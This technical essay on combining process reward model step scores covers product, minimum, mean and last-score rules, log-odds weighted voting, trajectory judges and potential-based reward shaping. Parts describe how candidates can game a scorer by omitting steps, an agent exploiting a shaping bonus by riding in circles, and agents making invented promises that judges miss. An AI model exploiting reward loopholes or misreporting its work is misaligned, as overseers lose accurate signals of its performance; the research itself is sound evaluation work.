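| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Today, the agent values playing tomorrow at 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.27. But tomorrow it faces the same choice as today with the same values, 0.50 for playing and 0.30 for working, so it again prefers to play for one more day. It never starts work, and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

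The agent would behave sensibly if it could account for having already played. A *Markovian* reward prevents this because it depends only on the current state and action. Pitis proves that no Markovian combination of objectives with arbitrary discount factors can satisfy both Harsanyi's assumptions and *dynamic consistency*, which requires the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions to match the preferences it will have tomorrow. The theorem also assumes that every objective affects the result and that there are three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

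The proof compares two ways of calculating the same difference. Take two plans from tomorrow onwards that are equally good for play but whose values for work differ by d. Let w be the weight on work.

- If we discount first and then combine, the plans differ today by w × 0.9 × d.
- If we combine first and then discount by the combined objective's own factor γ, they differ by γ × w × d.

The two must be equal, so γ is 0.9. But the same argument with two plans that are equally good for work gives a γ of 0.5, and the combined objective cannot have both discount factors. A weighted sum works if all objectives share one discount factor.

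Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on the history. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight of each objective by that objective's discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after the first day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing on the second day is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent starts work as planned. The agent stores only one extra number per objective, and if we count these numbers as part of the state, the reward is Markovian again.

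The drawback is that the first day's preferences override all later ones. After ten days, the weight on play is 0.3% of the weight on work. Pitis therefore also proposes *historical discounting*, which gradually moves the weights back towards their starting values or towards new preferences. He tests this on an agent that slowly comes to value occasional play. With a setting of 0.95, where 1 would mean full commitment to the first day's plan, the agent plays once, works for 23 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this plan is worth 3.16, close to the maximum of 3.20.

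In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv had found a similar conflict in groups of people who share a stream of consumption but discount it differently. They prove that even if each person is time-consistent, any method of combining their preferences must be time-inconsistent if it respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. Non-dictatorial voting does not help, because it produces intransitive choices.

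Averaging the discount factors from Pitis's example shows how the inconsistency arises. The average weight on a reward is 1 today, 0.70 tomorrow and 0.53 the day after. The first day of delay reduces the weight by 30% and the second by 24%, and after many days each further day reduces it by only about 10%. A group with these weights would take 1 unit today over 1.35 tomorrow, but if both options were ten days further away, it would prefer to wait for the larger one. Economists call this pattern *present bias*, and Jackson and Yariv treat it as a consequence of fair aggregation. Pitis's agent avoids it by keeping the weights that follow from its first decision, while a group that reconsiders from scratch each day would not keep them.

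For trajectories, the conflict matters only if the agent chooses repeatedly. In best-of-N, a developer compares finished attempts once, so no later decision can contradict the first. But if a search picks each next step by combining scores from one scorer with a discount factor of 0.9 and another with a factor of 1, the agent could keep postponing a necessary action that takes extra work, such as checking a calculation. The simplest precaution is to give both scorers the same discount factor before adding their scores.

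## How should the step scores of a language model be combined?

A PRM gives a solution one score per step, but best-of-N needs one number per solution. Early work paid little attention to the formula. *Let's Verify Step by Step* multiplied the scores. It found only a minor difference between the product and the minimum, according to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026). *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained PRMs on easy mathematics problems and used them to judge solutions to hard ones. It used the minimum to pick the single best solution, and the product when solutions voted on an answer. Later comparisons disagree about which rule is best, partly because the scores of different PRMs do not mean the same thing.

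### Five rules and what they assume about errors

For a solution with T steps scored s₁ to s_T, the usual rules are:

- *Product*: s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T
- *Minimum*: the lowest of the scores
- *Arithmetic mean*: (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T
- *Geometric mean*: (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T)^(1/T)
- *Last score*: s_T

If each score is the probability that the step is correct given that every earlier step is correct, the product of the scores is exactly the probability that the whole solution is free of errors. This holds even if the steps are not independent. Gadetsky and colleagues define their PRM's scores this way. With such scores, the probability that the first error comes at step 4 is s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × (1 − s₄).

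If a scorer judges each step on its own, the scores alone do not determine the probability that all the steps are correct. Suppose each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being correct. If the steps are always either all correct or all wrong, the whole solution has a 95% chance of being correct. If errors are independent, the chance is about 60%, and if no solution ever contains more than one error, it is 50%. Taking the minimum of the step scores gives 95%, the highest probability consistent with those scores.

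The arithmetic mean estimates the share of steps that are correct, so good steps can make up for a bad one. That might suit a report whose sections stand alone, but it doesn't suit a proof, which a single false step invalidates. The geometric mean also lets good steps make up for a bad one, though it falls further when a score is very low. The last score is appropriate if it already reflects everything before it, as an accurate forward-looking score does.

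| Rule | Ten steps at 0.95 | Twenty steps at 0.95 | Nineteen steps at 0.99 and one, not the last, at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The third solution very probably contains an error, yet its arithmetic mean equals that of the first two. Its geometric mean is lower, but one bad step lowers the geometric mean less in a longer solution. With 59 good steps instead of 19, the geometric mean would also reach 0.95.

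### When is a penalty for length a mistake?

Going from ten steps to twenty cuts the product of the step scores from 0.60 to 0.36, even though the steps are equally good. Zheng (2026) notes in *StrictPRMBench* that this effect was already known from work on scoring sequences, including machine translation.

The penalty is sometimes correct, because a longer solution has more places to go wrong. If 5% of the steps scored 0.95 are wrong, 0.36 is the correct probability that twenty of them are all right. The penalty becomes a bias when a PRM gives 0.95 to steps that are certainly right. Soft labels from Monte Carlo estimation make this more likely because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, many completely correct steps get labels below 1. If a solver finishes a problem correctly 90% of the time, a correct step may get a label of about 0.9, and ten such labels have a product of 0.35. The product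 also depends on where the developer divides the text, since splitting every step in two can lower it without changing the solution.

The minimum also tends to fall as solutions get longer, which the table doesn't show because all the scores are equal. Suppose a PRM mistakenly gives each correct step a 5% chance of scoring below 0.5, independently of the other steps. A correct solution with ten steps then has a 40% chance of a minimum below 0.5, and one with twenty steps has a 64% chance.

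The geometric mean removes the length penalty, which is too much if length adds risk. Zheng treats the product and the geometric mean as two cases of one formula, which adds the logarithms of the scores and divides by T^α, where T is the number of steps. This gives the same ranking as the product when α is 0 and as the geometric mean when α is 1. With α at 0.5, doubling the number of equally good steps multiplies the penalty by 1.41, compared with 2 for the product and 1 for the geometric mean. If all the candidates have the same number of steps, every value of α gives the same ranking.

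### Does the best rule depend on how the PRM was trained?

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, argue that the right way to combine step scores depends on how the training steps were labelled. If a person or a judge model labelled the steps as right or wrong, the scores are probabilities of correctness, and the product or minimum is reasonable. If the labels came from *rollouts*, the repeated completions used in Monte Carlo estimation, each score is a forecast of the final result, and multiplying the forecasts counts the same risk repeatedly. For example, a solution with an 80% chance of success at each of three steps would have a product of 0.51, even though its chance of success is still 80%. They therefore recommend using the last score for rollout-trained PRMs. They report that it did significantly better than the product and minimum across several of these PRMs, and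 that the opposite was true for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

Their detailed results only partly support this. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over seven benchmarks, when each PRM chose among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| PRM | Source of labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 64.1 | 64.2 | **64.5** |
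| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Rollouts | 63.9 | **64.2** | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 63.1 | **64.9** | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Rollouts | **65.4** | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human annotators | 64.7 | 64.9 | **65.6** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts checked by a judge model | 66.1 | **67.6** | 67.1 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Whole solutions only | 58.9 | 62.0 | **63.0** |

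Using the last score gives the best average for only one of the four rollout-trained PRMs, and for none of them when the solutions come from a model with 72 billion parameters.

One benchmark accounts for much of this. On MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, the last score often did far worse than the product. With the larger solver and RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, for example, it reached 67.1%, against 83.4% for the product. On average across the other six benchmarks, the last score is best for three of the four rollout-trained PRMs with the smaller solver and two of the four with the larger one, although two of those five leads are less than 0.1 points. The other benchmarks therefore give the recommendation some support, but a developer should test it before applying it to multiple-choice questions.

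The other half of the claim has better support. For the PRM trained on human labels, the minimum worked best on the smaller solver's solutions and the product worked best on the larger solver's. The product worked best on both solvers' solutions for Qwen's own 7B PRM, which was trained only on solutions where rollouts and a judge agreed on the location of the error.

Most of these differences are about a point, but EurusPRM-Stage2 did four points worse with the last score than with the minimum. For some PRMs the choice matters less because the last score is often the minimum. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the PRMs they examined, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. They interpret this as a sign that the PRMs' scores had come to depend more on the final answer than on the reasoning.

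Another method tested amounts to taking an arithmetic mean. A judge model marked each step 1 if correct and 0 if not, and the solution with the highest share of correct steps won. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, this solved 65.5% of problems for the smaller solver and 69.0% for the larger one. When the same judge compared whole solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament, the figures were 66.6% and 67.7%. Because the judge's task differed between the two methods, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

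Gadetsky and colleagues found almost no difference between the last score and the product. They trained their PRM without human labels or known answers. A language model reads several solutions at once, and its probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect", represented by plus and minus signs, supply the training signal. When used to choose among eight solutions from each of four solvers, the last score averaged 40.7%, 57.6%, 24.7% and 42.1% over three benchmarks, and the product 40.6%, 57.8%, 23.7% and 42.1%. This PRM estimates correctness, so the product should work better according to the Qwen argument. But the model is instructed to count every step after a wrong one as wrong too. If it follows this instruction, the last score already reflects any earlier error, which may be why it does about as well as the product.

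In the same paper, ten PRMs each chose among eight solutions from one solver. Their average accuracy ranged only from 60.0% to 60.8%, while at least one of the eight solutions was right 69.1% of the time. Changing the rule for combining step scores can therefore matter as much as changing the PRM.

For problems with pictures, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, chose the geometric mean for a different reason. They wanted a rule that responds to the size of every reward, so that adjusting the rewards could change which solution wins. Their method compares what a solution claims about the picture with facts that a separate model extracts from the picture. If the claims look unreliable, it pulls the rewards of the steps that depend on the picture towards a neutral value. Under the minimum, adjusting any step but the lowest-scoring one would usually have no effect.

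They also use a geometric mean to combine the support for each claim into one reliability score, reasoning that a single misread fact can invalidate the whole solution. This works for short lists of claims. If one claim has support of 0.01 and the rest have full support, reliability falls to 0.40 with five claims but only to 0.79 with twenty.

### What happens when someone deletes a step?

Zheng's benchmark tests the rules on the same step scores. A language model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote 32 solutions to each problem from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Seven reward models scored the steps. Five are PRMs, and the other two are general reward models that Zheng adapted by scoring each partial solution.

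For each problem, the test copies the solution that ranks first under a default rule (the minimum for the five PRMs and the last score for the other two) and deletes one step from the copy, leaving a gap in the reasoning but keeping the final answer. The reward model rescores the shortened copy, which then replaces a candidate other than the original in the batch. If a rule now selects a different solution, Zheng counts a *flip*.

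Multiplying the step scores would probably reward leaving out steps. If the other scores stay the same, deleting a step with score s divides the product by s, so the product rises whenever s is below 1, even if the step was essential. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted score was below the original geometric mean. The minimum rises only if the deleted step had the single lowest score, and the last score changes only if the last step is deleted. In Zheng's example, a solution has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Deleting the third step raises the product from 0.45 to 0.65 (43%) and the geometric mean from 0.82 to 0.87 (5%).

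In practice, deleting a step may lower the other scores, because a later step no longer follows from what came before. In a separate test, the reward models' scores did reflect such gaps to some extent. For all seven models on both benchmarks, deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting a redundant one. The difference was 33.5 percentage points for Qwen's 7B PRM on GSM8K. The necessary and redundant deletions came from different problems, however, which may account for some of the difference. Whether a shortened copy wins also depends on the other 31 candidates, so algebra alone isn't enough to predict the flips.

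The product flipped more often than the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of reward model and benchmark. Its flip rate was 9.65 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 8.46 to 10.86), and the difference was statistically significant in 11 of the 14 combinations after correction for multiple tests. The difference ranged from 0.7 points for the Qwen PRM on GSM8K (4.0% against 3.2%) to 26.7 points for the smaller of the two adapted models (32.6% against 5.9%). The product also flipped more often than the minimum, by 10.1 points on average, and more often than the last score, by 12.7.

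Some flips may have happened only because the shortened copy replaced a candidate that one of the rules had been selecting. Zheng therefore repeated the analysis without those cases, which left 4,459 of 4,622 records. The average difference between the product and the geometric mean was 0.0986, and 11 of the 14 differences were again significant.

These flips did not produce a clear difference in accuracy. Zheng compared the two rules on the original batches, with no deletions, using the Qwen PRM. The rules selected different solutions for 121 of the 500 GSM8K problems and 216 of the 500 MATH-500 problems. Yet each chose a correct solution for 447 GSM8K problems, and on MATH-500 the product did so for 372 problems and the geometric mean for 369. In all but 19 of the 337 disagreements, the two selected solutions were both right or both wrong.

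Final answers are therefore a weak test of these two rules. Zhang and colleagues make a related criticism of best-of-N benchmarks. Solvers often reach a correct answer through flawed steps, so a PRM that correctly penalises those steps may score lower on the benchmark.

Zheng also reports which of the selected solutions human annotators preferred. In 200 cases, the rules disagreed after a step was deliberately removed, which leaves a visible defect. Most annotators preferred the geometric mean's solution in 113 of these cases, preferred the product's in one, and had no preference in 84. The other two had no majority. The solutions differed in length by design, so the annotators may have preferred the longer ones for their length. In a separate set of 420 comparisons from unedited batches, most annotators had no preference in 374, so they mostly did not care about the ordinary disagreements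 between rules.

The evidence against the product is weakest for the Qwen PRM. With the doubtful cases removed, the product flipped on 12 of 397 GSM8K problems and the geometric mean on 7. On MATH-500, the product flipped on 17 of 302 problems and the geometric mean on 11. Neither difference was significant. A pilot with Qwen's 72B PRM was also inconclusive, with 13 flips for the product and 8 for the geometric mean on 143 problems.

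All the solutions came from one model, and all the problems were mathematical. The public records lack the step scores of the shortened copies in the main test, so other researchers would have to score the copies again to try a new rule on the same test. Zheng withdrew an earlier claim of support from three independent experts because their completed files were identical. The benchmark does not establish that a rule with fewer flips will lead to more correct answers, but it does give developers a reason to avoid multiplying step scores if candidates might omit steps, especially with a weaker scorer.

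### Letting solutions vote on the answer

Several solutions in a batch often reach the same final answer. *Majority voting* returns the most common answer without using the PRM, and it is hard to beat. In the Qwen experiments with the smaller solver, it solved 66.2% of problems. Nine of the eleven PRMs solved fewer, whichever of the three rules was used. The two exceptions were Qwen's own PRMs.

A *PRM-weighted vote* adds up the scores of all the solutions that give each answer. Best-of-N uses only the order of the solutions, but a weighted vote also uses the sizes of their scores, so two rules for combining steps can rank the solutions identically and still select different answers. Suppose three solutions have ten steps each. Two give the answer 12 and each have a geometric mean step score of 0.80, and the third gives 15 and has a geometric mean of 0.95. The products of their step scores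 are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.60, which put the solutions in the same order. If the weights are geometric means, 12 wins the vote by 1.60 to 0.95, but if they are products, 15 wins by 0.60 to 0.21. Products exaggerate the differences between solutions and so bring the vote closer to best-of-N, while geometric means bring it closer to a simple majority.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the weights from probability theory in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*. Suppose the batch contains m different answers. The solver gives the correct one with probability q and each of the others with probability (1 − q)/(m − 1). The PRM gives a solution the score p with probability f₁(p) if its answer is correct and f₀(p) if it is wrong. The solutions are independent, and before seeing them we consider all m answers equally likely to be correct.

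Now suppose the correct answer is 12. Each solution that answers 12 contributes a factor of q × f₁(p) to the probability of the batch we observe, and every other solution contributes f₀(p) × (1 − q)/(m − 1). We can divide by the second expression for every solution in the batch, because the result of multiplying them all together is the same whichever answer is correct. Only the solutions that answer 12 still contribute anything. Taking logarithms turns their factors into a sum, in which each solution has the weight

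w = log[f₁(p) / f₀(p)] + log[q(m − 1) / (1 − q)]

The answer with the highest total weight is the most probable. The first term measures how strongly the PRM's score indicates that an answer is correct, and the second measures how much the solver's vote should count without the PRM. If the scores carry no information, the first term is zero and every vote has the same weight. This gives ordinary majority voting when q is above 1/m. When q is below 1/m, the solver gives the correct answer less often than each wrong one, so each vote counts against the answer it was cast for.

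Suppose a batch has three different answers and the solver is right half the time, so the second term is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose also that 60% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones get a high score, while 10% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones get a low score. A high-scoring solution then has a weight of log 3 + 0.69 = 1.79, and a low-scoring one has a weight of log 0.2 + 0.69 = −0.92. If three solutions with a low score of 0.3 answer 17 and one with a high score of 0.85 answers 12, majority voting picks 17, and so does the PRM-weighted vote, by 0.90 to 0.85. Log-odds weighting picks 12, by 1.79 to −2.75.

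If a solution has a negative weight, adding it can make the answer it supports lose. Under majority rule, as Kenneth May characterised it, an extra vote always counts in favour of the answer it supports. The departure from majority rule is deliberate, because a low PRM score for a solution is evidence that its answer is wrong.

### How well do the log-odds weights work?

The weights depend on quantities that a developer does not know, so Kuang and colleagues estimate them from a set of calibration problems with known answers. One version estimates f₁ and f₀ directly and uses the PRM's scores on each new batch to estimate q. Of two simpler versions, one uses the weight p − b and the other uses logit(p) − logit(b), where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). In both, a solution that scores below b counts against its answer. The researchers try many values of b and keep the one that works best on the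 calibration problems.

The next table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH with 32 solutions per problem, averaged over five solvers. The last column uses weights estimated from the correct answers to the test problems, so it shows what ideal weights could achieve.

| PRM | Best-of-N | Majority | PRM-weighted | Logit weights | Ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 52.7 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 61.7 |
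| Qwen-PRM-7B | 61.8 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 63.3 | 66.5 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 58.3 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.6 | 65.3 |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 58.9 | 57.1 | 59.7 | 61.5 | 65.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 65.3 | 59.2 | 63.5 | 65.9 | 68.4 |

The logit weights beat the PRM-weighted vote in every row, by 0.2 to 3.2 points. The Skywork row is not directly comparable with the others, because its majority-vote accuracy differs for two of the five solvers. Majority voting ignores the PRM, so the underlying data must differ.

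On MATH-500, with 112 solutions per problem, the gains for the same five PRMs were smaller, ranging from -0.1 to 2.4 points, with four of the five below one point. Kuang and colleagues emphasise the savings in computation instead. Across 35 pairs of solver and PRM, the logit weights matched the PRM-weighted vote with an average of about 37% of the computation on MATH and 21% on MATH-500. These savings sound larger than the gains in accuracy because accuracy rises slowly with the number of solutions, so a small gain can replace many solutions.

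The version closest to the theory, which estimates f₁, f₀ and q, usually did worse than the logit weights. With Qwen-PRM-7B it solved 60.2% of the MATH problems, slightly fewer than the PRM-weighted vote. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to differences between problems. A score of 0.7 may be strong evidence of correctness on one problem and weak evidence on another. For most PRMs, their estimate of q was also wrong by more than 0.2 on average. When they replaced the real scores with artificial ones that followed the same two distributions on every problem, this version became the best practical method, with 57.1% against 55.8% for the logit weights. They tried and failed to train a model to predict the right weights for each problem.

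Calibration needs little data, 100 problems for MATH-500 and 1,000 for MATH, and it transferred fairly well between subjects. In a test on eleven subjects outside competition mathematics, such as law and chemistry, the logit weights averaged 58.8% and the PRM-weighted vote 57.7%. When the researchers calibrated on one subject and tested on the others, the logit weights averaged 58.2% and the vote 57.6%.

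Two of the formula's assumptions are doubtful. Solutions from the same solver are not independent, and wrong answers are rarely all equally likely, because many solutions may contain the same mistake. If a trap in the question leads half the solutions to the answer 17, their agreement is weak evidence that 17 is correct, but the formula counts each solution as separate evidence.

The full formula also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose q is 0.5 and there are two answers, so the second term is zero. Two solutions answer X, each with a first term of 0.5, and one answers Y with a first term of 1.5. Y wins by 1.5 to 1.0. If another solution introduces a third answer and q stays the same, the second term becomes 0.69 for every vote, and X wins by 2.39 to 2.19. The rationale for this reversal is that two wrong solutions are less likely to agree by chance when there are more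 possible wrong answers. The logit weights with a fixed b do not produce such reversals.

Any kind of voting requires a program to check whether two solutions have the same answer. This is easy when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter. Two proofs, or two agents' edits to software, rarely match exactly, so developers usually have to rely on a score for each whole trajectory.

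## Should the final evaluation override the earlier ones?

Keeping only the last score violates Arrow's non-dictatorship condition, and with real process reward models (PRMs) it was the best rule for some models and the worst for others. There is still a strong argument for it from probability theory, provided that the last scorer uses all the information available to the earlier ones.

### The last forecast already contains the earlier ones

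Let Y be 1 if a trajectory succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose the score at point t is the exact probability of success given everything so far, so s_t = E[Y | I_t], where I_t is the information available at t. Later points have all the information that earlier ones had. By the *law of iterated expectations*, if we average a well-informed forecast over the cases that a less informed observer cannot tell apart, we get the less informed observer's forecast. Now take an observer who sees only the scores s₁ to s_T:

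E[Y | s₁, …, s_T] = E[E[Y | I_T] | s₁, …, s_T] = E[s_T | s₁, …, s_T] = s_T

The first equality follows from the law because I_T determines every score on the list. The last equality holds because s_T is on the list. So someone who knows all the scores should predict success from the last score alone.

Suppose one candidate has success forecasts of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and a rival has 0.7 at all three points. Ranking by the minimum puts the rival first, by 0.7 to 0.5, although the rival fails 30% of the time and the other candidate is certain to succeed. The early 0.5 was a good forecast when the solver had done little, but later steps removed the doubt. Ranking by the mean or the product gives the right order here, but both would also place forecasts of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 above a steady 0.6, even though the steady candidate now has the better chance.

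This argument requires more than calibration. If 60% of solutions succeed, a scorer that gives every finished solution 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Developers can use stored trajectories to test whether the final score omits useful information from earlier steps. Among trajectories with a final score near 0.7, the success rate should be the same whether the score halfway through was high or low. A PRM whose score at step 40 no longer reflects what happened at step 3 would fail this test.

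### How much should a noisy last score count?

Suppose an early reading x₁ and a late reading x₂ estimate the same chance of success. Their errors are independent, average zero, and have variances v₁ and v₂. The weighted average w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂ has an error variance of w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w·v₁ = (1 − w)·v₂, so the best weight on the early reading is

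w = v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

Each reading's weight is inversely proportional to its variance. If the early and late readings each come from eight completions and the true chance is 50%, the weights are equal, and averaging reduces the standard error from 18 percentage points to 12.5. If the late reading comes from 32 completions instead, the early one gets a weight of 0.2.

The true chance usually also changes between the two points. If the change is unrelated to the errors and has variance q, the early reading estimates the current chance with an error variance of v₁ + q, and its weight falls to v₂ / (v₁ + v₂ + q). With eight completions at each point, its weight is 0.43 if the chance typically moves by 0.1 and 0.20 if it typically moves by 0.3. If the late reading is exact, v₂ is zero and the early one gets no weight, as in the argument from iterated expectations.

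Noise is especially harmful in best-of-N, because picking the highest score favors candidates that were overestimated by chance. If 16 candidates each have a true 50% chance of success, and each chance is estimated from eight completions, the highest estimate averages 80%.

Errors along one trajectory are rarely independent. If they have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the best weight on the early reading becomes

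w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If an early score has a standard error of 0.2 and a late one has a standard error of 0.1, the early score's weight depends on ρ, the correlation between their errors. The weight is 0.2 when ρ is 0 and falls to zero when ρ is 0.5, so the last score should then override the early one completely. When ρ is 0.8, the weight is −0.33, because an early score far above the late one suggests that the late one is too high as well. Correlation also reduces the benefit of adding more readings. If many equally noisy readings have pairwise error correlations of 0.5, averaging any number of them is no more precise than averaging two independent ones.

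Condorcet's jury theorem describes the limiting case in which yes-or-no verdicts are fully independent. A thousand perfectly correlated verdicts are no more reliable than one. If independent verdicts differ in reliability, and success and failure are equally likely beforehand and equally easy to recognise, the best weights are again log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is a verdict's chance of being right. A last verdict that is 90% reliable has a weight of 2.20, and an earlier one that is 70% reliable has a weight of 0.85. The last verdict should therefore override two such earlier verdicts that disagree with it, but not three.

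### What a judge of the finished result misses

The last evaluation of an agent often covers only its result, so the evaluator has not seen everything that an earlier one saw. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured what such a judge misses. In a simulated customer-support desk, a script handles refund requests correctly by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the policy, checking eligibility, paying or escalating, and replying. A program then makes one change to a copy of the run. The test set contains 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. Four of these kinds, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility, leave the reply unchanged.

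A language model with 14 billion parameters, shown only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of those four groups. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, because their requests and replies were identical to those in the faulty runs. When Mohammadi reran the prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the rates fell to between 20% and 26%, again with no difference between faulty and clean runs. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

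The model needed to see the steps, but its instructions also mattered. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it flagged these faults 69 percentage points more often than the clean originals. When it was told to check each step, the difference was 100 points.

The step-checking judge also missed some faults. In another group of faults, the reply ends with an invented promise, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the trajectory. The judge caught one wording, which apologised with a voucher, all eight times, but it caught the other three wordings only once in 42 attempts. A late evaluator can therefore miss a fault even when it has all the information it needs, as this judge did.

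Repeating the judgment did not help. A majority vote over three samples took about three times as long as a single pass and missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, compared with 41 for the single pass. Voting could not correct the errors because they were too similar across samples. In 32 of the 42 misses, none of the three samples had flagged the fault.

Planted faults may differ from those that agents make themselves. Mohammadi also had a language model run the desk in 60 episodes, and automatic checks found faults in 13, all of which had ended too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these 13, but also 18 of the 47 episodes that passed. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the faulty episodes and 4 of those that passed. Stopping early often shows in the reply, so reading only the reply was less of a handicap here. These figures are only a rough guide, because the checks could not detect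 two of the six kinds of fault and the same model acted as both agent and judge.

The answer also depends on how the developer defines success. An agent that refunds the correct amount without checking eligibility succeeds if only the amount matters, but fails if it must follow the procedure. The argument from iterated expectations works for either definition, but only if the last score predicts success as the developer defines it.

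### How reliably can judges score single steps?

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model judges on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its 305 tasks have an average of 9.2 subgoals each, which the agent must complete in order. An agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth both produce no final file, so a check of the final file gives both a score of zero. Evaluating the earlier steps can distinguish the two agents, but only if those evaluations are accurate.

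Human annotators answered up to four questions about each step. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, with a second human working independently. Scores are macro-F1, which weights "yes" and "no" answers equally even if one is rare, and a perfect score is 100.

| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does the step target? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
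| Is that subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

Each answer counts only if the judge got the previous question right, so the figure for completion leaves out many of the harder steps. But the judge also gave the correct final status for 94.1% of whole subgoals, compared with 95.6% for the human.

The model was therefore good at recognising finished work and much worse at recognising progress towards it. It was also too optimistic, calling subgoals infeasible in 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% in the human labels. More reasoning did not fix this. With reasoning switched off, the share was 9.7% and the feasibility score was higher, at 67.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that these questions are partly subjective, since a step can add both a useful function and a bug. The difference in accuracy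 is a reason for an aggregation rule to give more weight to a mark for a completed subgoal than to a mark for progress.

### Rewarding steps without changing the goal

Partial credit gives an agent more to learn from, but it can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. They report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, 2016).

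Klassen explains the problem with an example in which each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If each move in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward is worth 2 and a move back is still worth −1. Going forward and back then earns 1 each time, so an agent that does this forever earns more than one that reaches the goal. If each move in the wrong direction also loses an extra 3, the loop is worth −2 and the agent has no reason to repeat it. The general idea, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), is that the extra rewards around any loop should add up to zero when rewards are not discounted.

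Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a simple formula avoids the problem. Choose any function that gives each state a number, its *potential*, and write Φ_t for the potential after step t. The extra reward for step t is γΦ_t − Φ_{t−1}, where γ is the discount factor. When we add up these rewards with discounting, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

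γ^T·Φ_T − Φ₀

All attempts at a task start from the same state, so they share the same initial potential, Φ₀. If the potential is zero once an attempt has ended, the extra rewards add up to the same total for every attempt and cannot change which policy is best. Klassen notes that they shift every policy's value by the same amount, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

If the scores from the running example are used as potentials, without discounting and with a starting potential of 0.5, candidate A's scores of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.80 produce extra rewards of 0.45, −0.45 and 0.30, then −0.80 when the attempt ends and the potential returns to zero. B's extra rewards are 0.20, 0.20, −0.30 and −0.60. The total is −0.5 for A, B and C alike, so the last score has no effect on the ranking and only the outcome reward can separate the candidates. If the potential instead keeps its last value,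 the totals are 0.30 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.40 for C, which ranks them by last score alone. The gains used to train image models also add up this way.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that unless we know more about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. The textbook chapter *Reward Shaping* notes that this converse assumes a condition on the environment's transitions, and that Porteus had already published a version of the main result in 1975.

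Learning is easiest when the potential equals the true value of each state, so an accurate forward-looking score is a natural choice for the potential. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for several algorithms, a learner given extra rewards based on the potential makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its value estimates. The step scores therefore act as initial estimates that experience can correct. GRPO keeps no value estimates, so the equivalence does not directly apply to it.

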